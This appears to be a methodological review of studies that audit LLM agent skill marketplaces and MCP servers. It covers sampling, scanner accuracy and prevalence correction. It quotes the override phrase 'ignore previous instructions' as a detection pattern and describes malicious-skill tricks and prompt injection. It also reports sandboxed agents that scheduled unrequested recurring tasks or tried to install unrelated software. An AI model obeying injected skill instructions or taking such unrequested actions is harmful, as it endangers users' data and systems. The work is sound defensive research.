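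Of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang saw on ClawHub in June, 1,601 were gone 22 days later. They matched skills by ClawHub's internal identifier, because a renamed skill would otherwise look like one deletion and one new arrival. File information was missing for 5.12% of the skills that disappeared, compared with 0.38% of those that stayed. This suggests that auditors shouldn't treat deletions as random, though it doesn't show that the deleted skills were harmful.

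The best protection is to save copies early and often. Even then, auditors may not be able to match a scan result to the files behind it. Xiong and Zhang wanted to check ClawHub's scanners against skills whose exact files they held. Their archive of files came from a public repository, which they last copied on 20 March. When they tried to update the archive in June, they could no longer reach the repository. They had scan results from June for 61,990 skills, but only 276 passed their checks for a unique match, an unchanged version and a complete set of files. They say their results apply only to those 276 skills.

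### Drawing a sample and weighting it

A fast scanner can inspect a whole catalogue, but running each skill or reading it by hand takes too long. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* had to run each skill it tested in an isolated environment, so it used a random 10% of the 170,226 skills on skillsmp.com. In a simple random sample, each skill has the same chance of selection, so the rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the whole list.

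A simple random sample may contain too few skills of a rare kind. Auditors can avoid this with a stratified sample, in which they divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a chosen number from each. Liu and colleagues did this for the 1,218 skills they sorted by purpose. Only 11.5% of the skills in their full collection contain scripts, but they raised the share to 40% in the sample to study flaws in code.

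This changes the overall rate, because skills with scripts are flagged more often:

| Stratum | Share of the collection | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with scripts | 11.5% | 40.6% |
| Skills without scripts | 88.5% | 24.2% |

The rate for the whole collection is the average of the two flag rates, weighted by the size of each stratum:

0.115 × 40.6% + 0.885 × 24.2% = 26.1%

A sample with equal numbers of skills with and without scripts would have an overall flag rate of 0.5 × 40.6% + 0.5 × 24.2% = 32.4%. Only the mix of skills has changed. A difference in mix can also make one catalogue look worse than another. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub skills, which would give an overall rate of 31.4% at the same two flag rates.

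To correct for oversampling, auditors weight each skill by its stratum's share of the catalogue divided by that stratum's share of the sample. In Liu and colleagues' sample, a skill with scripts gets a weight of 0.115 / 0.40 = 0.29, and one without gets 0.885 / 0.60 = 1.48. They multiplied these by a second set of weights because they had drawn half of the sample from each marketplace, although skills.rest supplied 64.4% of the collection. Weighting lowered the sample's vulnerability rate from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% for the full collection.

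The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. With the flag rates in the table, a sample containing 40% skills with scripts should have a rate of about 30.8%, not 38.7%. The difference may arise because Liu and colleagues also deliberately included more skills with rare vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection. That choice needs its own weight, but the weights they describe correct only for scripts and marketplaces. For the script weights alone to turn 38.7% into 27.3%, about 63% of the sampled skills with scripts would have to be vulnerable, compared with 40.6% in the full collection.

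Readers can often spot an unweighted sample by checking whether the overall rate lies between the rates of the two groups that make up the whole, as it must. Liu and colleagues report that 47.9% of skills with five or more outside dependencies are vulnerable, and 36.8% of those with fewer. They label these figures as covering all 31,132 skills, but both are well above the overall rate of 26.1%, so they must come from a different set, perhaps the sample of 1,218.

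Weighting cannot correct for a stratum that the auditors never sampled. Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out the most popular skills, which already receive a lot of scrutiny, and the skills that nobody uses. They say that their rates should not be applied to whole marketplaces. Their ClawHub results show how much selection can matter. Of the first 862 skills they covered, 6.3% showed signs of a threat. They then added 1,500 more, chosen by number of downloads, and the overall rate fell to 3.6%, which implies a rate of only about 2% among the added skills.

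### How many components to inspect

For a simple random sample, the number of components needed depends on the expected rate p and the margin of error e that the auditors will accept:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, so about 95 of 100 such samples would give a range containing the true rate. To estimate a rate of around 26% to within 2 percentage points, the auditors need 3.84 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 0.0004, or about 1,850 components. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many, about 7,400.

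The size of the catalogue makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. The required sample falls from 1,850 to about 1,750 for a catalogue of 31,132 skills, and stays at 1,850 for one with millions. The study that drew 17,022 skills from skillsmp.com aimed for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. It assumed a rate of 50%, which requires the largest sample, but even then about 15,100 skills would have been enough.

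These margins are too wide for rare problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their collection were malicious. At that rate, a sample of 1,850 would contain about three malicious skills, and an estimate of "0.16%, plus or minus 2 points" would be useless. To measure this rate to within a quarter of its value, auditors would need to inspect about 38,000 skills.

The formula also assumes that auditors select each skill separately. Sometimes they select repositories and take several skills from each, as Pandey and colleagues did on skillsmp.com. An author tends to write skills in similar ways, so auditors learn less from the author's second skill than from the first. Among the most active publishers in Liu and colleagues' data, one had 95 of 132 skills flagged (72.0%) and another had 24 of 142 (16.9%). If each selected repository contributes m skills and the correlation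 between their results is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four skills per repository and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the required sample grows from 1,850 skills to about 3,500. One publisher supplied 266 of the 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues collected, and they warn that a margin of error calculated as if the skills were independent would be too narrow.

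A catalogue may contain vulnerable components even if a sample from it contains none. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random draws include no vulnerable components is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than that.

Pandey and colleagues found no missed threats in 140 unflagged skills, which puts the upper limit on the rate of missed threats at 3/140, or 2.1%. At that rate, about 126 of all 5,971 unflagged skills would be threats, equal to more than a third of the 338 that the scan flagged. Holzbauer and colleagues had two reviewers examine 18 repositories that contained flagged skills, and both judged all 18 to be harmless. For a sample this small, 3/n slightly overstates the upper limit, but the exact limit on the share of such repositories that are harmful is still 15%.

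## Detecting vulnerabilities with rules, language models and live tests

Auditors can look for vulnerable components in a sample by searching the files for known patterns, having a language model read them, or running the components and watching what they do. SkillScan, Liu and colleagues' scanner, uses the first two methods in three stages.

### Pattern rules for scripts and instructions

SkillScan first applies rules that search for specific text. One rule matches Python code that reads an environment variable, another matches commands that run with administrator rights, and a third matches commands that download a script and run it immediately. In SKILL.md files, the rules also match suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and the locations of sensitive files.

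A rule like this flags harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and can even flag a warning against a dangerous command because the warning quotes the command. Liu and colleagues made the rules broad so that they would miss few vulnerable skills, and relied on a later stage to remove false alarms. The rules flagged 11,703 skills, or 37.6% of the collection.

Instructions matter more than scripts. The flag rates given earlier for skills with and without scripts imply that about 6,700 of the 8,126 flagged skills (82%) have no scripts. The instructions in these skills can still contain commands for the agent to run. One of the paper's real examples of downloading and running outside code comes from the installation steps in a SKILL.md file.

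### Text classifiers and the list of candidates

The second stage uses LLM Guard, an open-source library of scanners for text that goes into language models. Liu and colleagues ran ten of these scanners on each skill to detect passwords, invisible characters and attempts to manipulate a model, among other things. This stage can catch requests that contain no suspicious code, such as an instruction to include the user's login keys in a summary.

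A skill was flagged if any of the ten scanners gave a result above its threshold, so a single oversensitive scanner could raise the rate. Two scanners reacted to compressed code and forcefully worded documentation. Raising their thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 improved precision from 71.2% to 82.8% during calibration.

A skill became a candidate for the third stage if either the rules or the classifiers flagged it:

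| Result | Skills | Share of all 31,132 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rules | 11,703 | 37.6% |
| Flagged by the classifiers | 1,272 | 4.1% |
| Flagged by both | 128 | 0.4% |
| Flagged by at least one (candidates) | 12,847 | 41.3% |
| Flagged after the third stage | 8,126 | 26.1% |

If the researchers had required both stages to flag a skill, the final rate would have been at most 0.4%. Two unrelated tests with these flag rates would both flag about 480 skills by chance, which is more than these two stages did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the stages complement each other. That is plausible, but the small overlap also means that almost every candidate depends on one stage alone. That stage is usually the rules, which flagged at least 86% of the skills in the final count.

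The 18,285 skills that neither of the first two stages flagged counted as not vulnerable. The third stage applied a language model only to flagged skills, so it could lower the vulnerability rate from 41.3% but not raise it.

### The language model's verdict

In the third stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each candidate's instructions, scripts and metadata, along with the list of 14 vulnerability patterns. It had to decide whether the skill was vulnerable, give its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and cite evidence. Liu and colleagues then applied three rules:

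- If the model confirmed a vulnerability with a confidence of at least 0.6, the skill counted as vulnerable.
- If the model confirmed one with lower confidence, the skill was uncertain and did not count.
- If the model disagreed with a pattern rule, it needed a confidence of at least 0.8 to overturn the rule's finding.

This left 8,126 skills flagged and 1,203 uncertain, and cleared the other 3,518. On the hand-labelled test skills, adding the model's verdict to the rules raised precision from 71.4% to 86.7% but lowered sensitivity from 91.2% to 82.5%.

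The 0.6 threshold lowers the rate because uncertain skills are not counted as vulnerable. Counting them all would have raised it from 26.1% to about 30%. The researchers reviewed 50 uncertain skills by hand and judged 22 to be vulnerable and 19 sound, while experts disagreed about the other 9. If 44% of all the uncertain skills were vulnerable, as in this sample, counting that share would add about 530 skills and bring the rate to 27.8%.

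The 0.8 threshold raises the rate because it keeps some skills in the count that the model classified as sound. Liu and colleagues chose it because a model can miss a subtle attack or accept an innocent-sounding explanation. But the two thresholds together can produce odd results. Suppose a pattern rule flags two skills, and the model classifies the first as vulnerable with a confidence of 0.55 and the second as sound with a confidence of 0.75. Only the second counts as vulnerable. The paper doesn't report how many skills were counted as vulnerable even though the model classified them as sound.

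### Verdicts that change between runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same skill, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Liu and colleagues found that 5.5% of verdicts changed across three runs of the model, and 9.0% changed across three wordings of the prompt. According to the main text, the repeated runs covered all the candidates, but an appendix gives the counts as 11 and 18 out of 200 skills.

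The model's verdict changed in both tests for seven skills, so it changed at least once for 22 of the 200, or 11%. If the changes were random, only about one skill would have changed verdict in both tests. The model's verdicts seem to be inconsistent for a particular set of borderline skills, and running it again would not settle whether those skills are vulnerable.

Liu and colleagues estimate that this instability could move the overall rate by about 1.4 percentage points at worst. Their calculation covers only the skills for which the model overruled a pattern rule, although the model could also reverse its decisions on skills it had confirmed. If 11% of all 12,847 candidates changed in the same direction, the rate would move by 4.5 points, but in practice some changes would cancel out. The researchers advise anyone repeating the study to expect a difference of 2 to 3 points.

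Switching to another model can make far more difference. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, gave the same skills to four language models and kept the rest of their method unchanged:

| Model | Skills judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% |

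These models are fairly small, and stronger ones might agree more closely. Still, a flag rate from a language model means little unless the auditors name the model and publish the prompt.

### General code scanners on skills

Developers already scan their code for security flaws, so an auditor might ask whether skills need a special scanner. Liu and colleagues tested SkillScan and three general scanners on 50 skills with vulnerabilities and 50 without. The general scanners were Bandit, which checks Python code; Semgrep, which matches patterns in many programming languages; and Snyk Code, a commercial product that also uses machine learning.

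| Scanner | Vulnerable skills found | Precision | Prompt injection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 29 of 50 (58%) | 91.2% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 32 of 50 (64%) | 87.4% | 0% |
| Snyk Code | 34 of 50 (68%) | 84.8% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 41 of 50 (82%) | 86.0% | 78.6% |

The general scanners found no prompt injection because they aren't built to assess instructions in ordinary language. This gap is serious for users but has little effect on the overall rate, because SkillScan found prompt injection in only 209 of the 31,132 skills (0.7%).

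The lack of scripts in most skills is a bigger problem. Bandit reads only Python, so its 29 correct flags suggest that at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable skills contained Python scripts. In the full collection, only about 18% of flagged skills contain scripts in any language. Bandit would therefore find at most about 18% of those skills, compared with 58% in the test, unless someone first extracted the code from the instructions.

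The test results also need some caution because the paper contradicts itself. One appendix reports this comparison, but another says the team did not benchmark SkillScan against these tools and mentions only an informal trial on 50 skills.

### Analysing the code of MCP servers

General code scanners are better suited to MCP servers, which are ordinary programs. GitHub's CodeQL, one of the most widely used, turns a program's code into a database that auditors can search with queries. A query can follow data through the program, for instance from a tool's argument to a database command. A simple text rule would flag the database command wherever it appeared, but CodeQL can determine whether text from outside reaches it without passing through a safety check.

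In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL on 222 GitHub repositories containing MCP servers written in Python. They chose repositories with more than 100 stars and updates since the start of 2025, and downloaded them in January 2026. They also ran Joern, another tool that follows data through code, with 54 queries they had drafted with a language model. On some repositories they used a third scanner, from Cisco, on at most five files each.

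The scanners found at least one weakness in 191 of the 222 repositories, or 86.0%. They reported 15,962 findings, an average of 84 per affected repository. The most common weakness was missing authorisation, where the code does not check whether a user may perform an action. It accounted for 30.4% of findings and appeared in 154 repositories. Missing authentication, where the code does not check who the user is, appeared in 129.

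One reason for the high rate is that a single match anywhere in a repository is enough. Suppose that each of 54 queries wrongly flagged 3% of sound repositories, independently of the others. The share of sound repositories with at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.97⁵⁴ = 81%

The 3% figure is invented, and real errors would probably overlap more. But queries that each wrongly flag only 3% of sound repositories could together flag most of them. The share wrongly flagged rises with more queries and with larger repositories.

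Another reason is that the code doesn't show how someone will deploy the server. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates only with the agent there may not need authentication. A company might put its server behind a separate login system. In both cases, the code would look the same as the code of a server open to anyone on the internet. Kumar and colleagues treat every client as untrusted, which makes sense for a public server but is strict for a private one.

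They also give each repository a risk score, but this doesn't solve the problem because the score is based on general information about each type of weakness, such as how often attackers exploit it, and not on the particular server. One type, in which an attacker tricks a server into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf, scores only 5 out of 100. Kumar and colleagues link this type to prompt injection and warn that the score may understate its risk.

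### Testing MCP servers over the internet

Auditors can send requests to a running server instead of guessing how it is set up. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including MCP catalogues, package stores and records of website certificates. A program sent each address the message that normally opens an MCP connection and checked for a valid reply. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. An outside scan in May had found about 21,000 public MCP endpoints, so the 640 are a small share of the total and may not be typical.

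Padilla then tested 414 of the servers with Corvus, a scanner made for the study. Some of its 34 test modules inspect the information a server provides about its tools, and others call the tools and look for unusual responses. In one case, a specially written search query produced a much larger response than a normal query, which showed that the server was treating the query as part of a database command. The test did not require reading any of the returned documents.

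The best-known result is that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, did not use OAuth, a standard system for granting access. A server without OAuth can still require a password or key, although Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated. In the largest of the four rounds, 106 of 464 servers, or 22.8%, offered tools that anyone could use without credentials.

The 91.8% also depends on which servers were tested. Some of the 226 untested servers had refused the scanner's requests, as a well-protected server should. If all 226 used OAuth, only 59.4% of the 640 confirmed servers would lack it. According to the paper's ethics statement, testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which would make a high rate almost inevitable.

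Other problems were less common. Corvus reported command injection on 38 servers (9.2%) and signs of prompt injection on 22 (5.3%). Padilla manually reviewed the highest-confidence findings and registered 68 vulnerabilities as GitHub security advisories, which are notices about flaws in particular software. At the time of writing, 19 were public and the other 49 were confidential to give developers time to fix them.

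Dividing 68 by 414 gives 16.4%, but this is not the share of vulnerable servers, because one server can have several flaws and one advisory can cover software that runs on many servers. The advisories also include only what a single researcher could verify, and Padilla has not yet measured how often the individual test modules are right.

Live testing has other limits. It can't reach servers that run only on users' own computers, which may be the majority. Padilla also left out attacks that overload a server, because testing them could have disrupted real services. Servers can also disappear before anyone can repeat a test. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were no longer reachable three days later. A missing server may have moved to a new address with the same flaw, so its disappearance doesn't show that anyone fixed the flaw.

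### Running skills in a sandbox

A scan of a package can miss harmful components that their authors have disguised, and it misses content that a component fetches after installation. Running a skill in a sandbox can reveal some of what a scan misses. Hossain and colleagues combined scanning and sandboxing in SkillVetBench, which they tested on 78 skills from ClawHub that were known to be malicious and 22 harmless ones.

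A language model first checked each skill for signs of harm. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. This perfect score is hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. If the four models compared earlier judged these same 100 skills, the one that called 95% vulnerable must have flagged at least 17 harmless skills. The paper also reports the method's precision for each type of attack, and the lowest figure is 80%, which implies false alarms.

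Hossain and colleagues then installed some of the flagged skills in a sandbox, where an agent used them to carry out ordinary and hostile requests. The sandbox recorded the agent's commands, file changes and network connections. The researchers reclassified a skill from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if these records showed harmful behaviour, and 6 of the 78 met that criterion.

The other 72 may still be harmful, because a skill could enter the sandbox only if a marketplace scanner had also flagged it. The two scanners that the paper names flagged 29 and 15 of the malicious skills. If no other scanner counted, at most 44 of the 78 skills could have entered the sandbox, so at least 34 could not have been confirmed.

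The sandbox produced 261,891 lines of records, but the paper's description of the tests attributes them to only four skills. The researchers found that most harmful actions involved a few powerful tools, such as those for running commands, writing files and installing other skills. That seems likely in general. The records include 31,068 cases of privilege abuse and only 11 of data exposure, but four skills are too few to show how common each kind of attack is, and a single skill that repeats an action can add thousands of entries.

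It can also be hard to tell whether the skill or the agent is responsible for unsafe behaviour. In one test, researchers sent hostile requests to an agent using a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu, and the agent scheduled ten recurring tasks within 29 seconds. The combination was unsafe, but another agent might have refused. The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by 2026, so newer agents could behave differently with the same skills.

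A test can also seem to succeed when the skill never ran, so an auditor who relies on reported success may record a clean run by mistake. One of the four skills needed a browser program missing from the sandbox, yet all ten of its tasks reported success.

The sandbox's settings can also affect the result. Hossain and colleagues installed a skill that claimed to check for updates and asked the agent a routine question about versions. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program but failed because it didn't have administrator rights. The researchers say the installation would have succeeded on a computer that granted those rights without a password.

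## Checking the detector and correcting the measured rate

Every detection method makes mistakes, so auditors who want to know prevalence have to measure their scanner's error rates. They can then use those rates to correct the flag rate for the whole catalogue.

### Labelling skills by hand

A reference set is a set of components with trusted labels. Liu and colleagues made theirs from 200 skills. Two security researchers with penetration testing experience separately read each skill for 15 to 30 minutes, or 50 to 100 hours each in total. They recorded whether the skill was vulnerable, which of the four categories applied, and the evidence for their judgement. They had the definitions of the 14 patterns but couldn't see SkillScan's verdicts, which might have influenced them.

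The team kept these 200 skills separate from the 500 used to find the patterns and the 300 used to tune the rules. Testing on those 300 would have overstated the scanner's accuracy, because the team had adjusted the rules to fit them.

If the two researchers often disagreed, their labels would be a poor standard for judging a scanner. Simple agreement can mislead, though, because two people who label most skills as sound will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

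kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the final labels, 31.5% of the 200 skills are vulnerable. If both researchers had randomly labelled skills vulnerable at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.315² + 0.685² = 56.8% of them.

Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for whether a skill is vulnerable and 0.79 for its categories. They also report 34 disagreements, which they settled with a third researcher. A kappa of 0.83 implies about 15 disagreements over whether a skill is vulnerable, so these figures are consistent only if many of the 34 were about categories alone. If all 34 were about whether a skill is vulnerable, observed agreement would be 83% and kappa only 0.61. A widely used scale rates 0.61 as substantial agreement and 0.83 as almost perfect.

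A high kappa shows only that the researchers applied the definitions consistently. If both misunderstood the same trick, they would agree on the wrong label.

The comparison with SkillScan came out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 52 | 11 | 63 |
| Sound | 8 | 129 | 137 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

SkillScan's sensitivity is 52/63, or 82.5%, and its specificity is 129/137, or 94.2%. Of the 11 vulnerable skills it missed, five assembled a web address from several pieces of text, four described a harmful action in innocent language, and two ran harmful code only under certain conditions. The eight false alarms were four security tools, two harmless requests to well-known services, and two code examples in documentation.

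A reference set can test a scanner only on the kinds of attack it contains. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attack starts with a fake prerequisite that the user or agent has to install. A scanner that recognised only this trick would have a sensitivity of 86.3% on these skills while missing every other attack. *MalSkillBench* therefore also includes generated malicious skills that cover other attacks, and it reports results for the two groups separately.

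### From the flag rate to prevalence

The first section gave a formula for the flag rate. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence turns it into:

flag rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Auditors know everything in this equation except prevalence, so they can solve for it:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The scanner flagged 17% of components in the invented catalogue from the first section, and the correction gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 10%, the true prevalence.

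For SkillScan it gives:

(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 26.5%

With unrounded fractions the result is 26.4%, close to the flag rate of 26.1%. The correction is small because the scanner's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so it doesn't show that the scanner is almost always right. At a prevalence of 26.4%, SkillScan would have wrongly flagged about 1,340 sound skills and missed about 1,440 vulnerable ones. In a catalogue where 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag 9.7%.

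The correction works only if the scanner is as accurate on the catalogue as on the reference set. One reason to doubt this here is that, according to an appendix, Liu and colleagues deliberately included extra flagged skills in the reference set. This makes sensitivity look too high, because the extra skills include vulnerable ones that the scanner found but none that it missed.

They tried to compensate by giving all vulnerable skills one weight and all sound skills another. These weights can't change sensitivity, because they multiply the vulnerable skills the detector found and those it missed by the same number. Yet the paper reports that sensitivity rose from 82.5% to 83.8%.

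A safer method is to estimate the share of vulnerable skills separately among flagged and unflagged ones. In the reference set, 52 of the 60 flagged skills were vulnerable (86.7%), as were 11 of the 140 unflagged ones (7.9%). The paper doesn't combine these shares, but weighting them by the size of each group in the full collection gives:

0.261 × 86.7% + 0.739 × 7.9% = 28.4%

This is two points higher than the Rogan-Gladen estimate and implies a sensitivity of about 80%.

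The second reason is that the reference set has a very different mix of vulnerabilities from the catalogue. Prompt injection appears in 37 of the 200 reference skills (18.5%), while SkillScan flagged it in only 0.7% of the catalogue. The published accuracy figures for prompt injection imply three or four false alarms among the 163 reference skills without it, or about 2%. SkillScan can't have wrongly flagged 2% of the catalogue when it flagged only 0.7% in total, and correcting with the 2% rate would give a negative prevalence. For prompt injection, at least, auditors can infer little about SkillScan's accuracy on the catalogue from its accuracy on the reference set.

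### How wide the interval should be

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from small samples. One more false alarm among the 137 sound skills would have lowered the corrected rate from 26.4% to 25.7%. Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, calculated with the delta method. This method works out how much the corrected rate changes when each input changes slightly, then adds up the resulting variances:

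variance of prevalence ≈ (prevalence / J)² × variance of sensitivity + ((1 − prevalence) / J)² × variance of specificity

Here J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.767. The variance of a share p measured on n skills is p × (1 − p) / n. For sensitivity, n should be the 63 vulnerable skills, because sensitivity is the share of vulnerable skills that the scanner catches. For specificity, n should be the 137 sound skills.

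A recalculation from the published counts, which is not in the paper, gives a wider interval:

| Input | Variance | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.825 × 0.175 / 63 = 0.00229 | (0.264 / 0.767)² = 0.119 | 0.00027 |
| Specificity | 0.942 × 0.058 / 137 = 0.00040 | (0.736 / 0.767)² = 0.920 | 0.00037 |
| Total | | | 0.00064 |

The square root of the total is 0.0253. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.0 points, so the interval runs from about 21.5% to 31.4%.

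The published interval appears to use all 200 skills for both inputs, which would give about 22.9% to 30.1%, close to the printed figures but not identical. The researchers' margins for the scanner's accuracy suggest the same mistake. They report sensitivity as 82.5% plus or minus 5.3 points, which is the margin for 200 skills. The margin for 63 skills is 9.4 points.

Specificity contributes more than half of the variance, even though the researchers measured it on twice as many skills as sensitivity. Most of the catalogue is sound, so a small error in the false alarm rate affects many skills. An auditor with time to label more skills would therefore learn a lot from labelling sound ones.

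Liu and colleagues say their rounded range of 23% to 30% allows for changes in the language model's verdicts, but it is no wider than the interval they calculated without allowing for those changes. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the hand labels or for the unusual mix of skills in the reference set.

### Why rare malice is harder to measure

The correction works reasonably well when about a quarter of the components are vulnerable. It breaks down for deliberate malware, which is much rarer. Suppose that 0.5% of the skills in a catalogue of 100,000 are malicious, and that a scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%:

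| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | 5,970 | 93,530 | 99,500 |
| Total | 6,370 | 93,630 | 100,000 |

The scanner flags 6.4% of the catalogue, almost thirteen times the true rate, and only 6% of its flags are right. For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to be 99.6%.

If the auditors knew that specificity was exactly 94%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would still recover the true rate of 0.5%. But if they estimated specificity at 95% from their reference set, the corrected rate would be 1.8%, and if they estimated it at 93%, the corrected rate would be −0.9%. A reference set with 137 sound skills estimates specificity only to within about 4 points, so the auditors couldn't use it to tell these cases apart. To estimate the malicious share to within a quarter of a percentage point, they would need to label about 63,000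 harmless skills by hand.

Real scans for malware show the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious only 3.7% of the skills that their first scan had flagged (157 of 4,287). They also tried Cisco's Skill Scanner, which matches text patterns. Even if it had found all 157, only 1.1% of its flags would have been correct. Its false alarms included test files with made-up passwords and routine commands for clearing a cache.

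*MalSkills*, a stricter scanner, did much better. Its developers confirmed 400 of its 620 flags, a precision of 65%. If their review was right, the scanner wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of harmless skills. They did not review the unflagged skills, so nobody knows how many malicious ones it missed.

Precision figures from test sets need careful interpretation when malware is rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their full method, but they measured it on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. They drew the malicious skills from the 157 that the method had already confirmed, and the harmless ones from skills that its first scan had not flagged. The test therefore included none of the difficult cases, such as password managers that behave suspiciously.

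The figure also doesn't match the reported errors. The team split the 300 skills into five groups and found an average of 0.6 false alarms per group, or three in total, so precision can be at most 150/153, or 98%. In a catalogue where 0.16% of skills are malicious, a scanner that found every malicious skill but wrongly flagged 3 in 150 harmless ones would have a precision of about 7%.

### Running and rereading the flagged skills

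Because the correction can't handle rare malice, auditors have to examine flagged components one at a time. The 25 high-severity skills that Liu and colleagues ran in isolation are a small example. SkillScan had flagged each with a confidence of at least 0.85, and each clearly appeared to read credentials or send data out:

| Result | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved as SkillScan predicted | 18 | 72% |
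| Suspicious but inconclusive, such as a failed connection | 4 | 16% |
| False alarm | 3 | 12% |

With so few skills tested, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% rate is about 52% to 86%. All three false alarms were security tools. The rate applies only to the scanner's most confident findings, which should be easier to confirm than the rest. The team's documentation of the test is also in some doubt, because they wrote in the paper's ethics statement that they ran no potentially malicious skills.

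The same team reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills and found clear evidence of intent, such as disguised code or connections to an attacker's website, in 23 of them (26.4%). This percentage happens to be almost the same as the overall flag rate, but it applies only to the highest-risk 0.3% of the collection. The 23 skills are 0.07% of all 31,132, which is a minimum because the team did not review the other flagged skills for intent.

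Liu, Chen and colleagues ran all of their candidate skills several times with different inputs, but for no more than 60 seconds. They counted a skill as malicious only if both reviewers thought it was at least probably malicious. They report that the reviewers agreed on 94.5% of the 762 skills reviewed, with a kappa of 0.89. This implies about 42 disagreements, but the paper mentions only nine.

The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum, and it is hard to tell how much higher the true number is. The team reread 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that the test had missed because they need more than one session. The other 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, such as code that runs only on a certain type of computer.

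An appendix calls this last group dormant malware. If that were true, the malicious share would rise from 0.16% to about 4.2%. This seems unlikely, because the researchers had already judged most of the 605 unconfirmed skills in their manual review to be harmless tools. Those alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed candidates, compared with the 4.9% they found on rereading. Harmless programs also often check the time or the type of computer before running something.

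The 94,093 skills that the first scan did not flag are another source of uncertainty. When choosing harmless skills for their test set, the researchers disagreed about 12 and replaced them, so they must have examined about 162 unflagged skills. If one of those 12 was malicious, the same rate across all unflagged skills would add about 580 malicious skills, nearly four times the number confirmed.

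The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation, but they are fairly weak evidence, since a marketplace has good reason to remove anything that security researchers report as malware.

The count also depends on how auditors treat copies. One attacker made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each imitating a different brand. Without them, the confirmed share would be 0.07%. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the ClawHub study with 76 confirmed malicious skills, also counts a skill again when someone republishes it under another name. Counting every copy makes sense for catalogue operators, who have to remove them all, but one attacker who publishes many copies can double the rate.

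### Comparing a skill with its repository

Running thousands of skills takes a lot of resources, so Holzbauer and colleagues instead checked whether flagged skills made sense as part of the GitHub projects that contained them. For example, a command that deletes files may look alarming on its own but ordinary in a project for cleaning up disks.

They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner (at high or critical severity) and their own language-model scanner had flagged. The same skill can appear in several repositories, so they counted 8,153 pairs of one skill and one repository. They excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no linked repository, and skills stored at the top level of a repository, which have no surrounding project to compare them with. They then drew 3,000 pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

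A language model was used to compare each skill with its repository's code and README file, and 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately. The model also classified whether the repository itself looked malicious. A skill-repository pair remained suspicious only if the skill matched the repository's code and the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool. Of the 2,887 pairs, 15 (0.52%) met these conditions.

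This rate covers only the 2,887 pairs, which came from skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. If the rate held for all 8,153 pairs, about 42 would remain suspicious, a number equal to about 0.02% of the 238,180 skills in the whole collection. Even this is not an estimate of prevalence, because the researchers did not check skills flagged by only one scanner or by neither.

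The check may also miss malicious skills. To save money, the researchers gave the model at most three files from each repository and 100 lines from each file, so harmful code elsewhere could go unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write a convincing README. The conditions also exclude a malicious skill slipped into an honest project, because the repository would look harmless. Another 121 pairs had a weak connection to their repository or belonged to a very immature project, but this was not enough to count them as suspicious.

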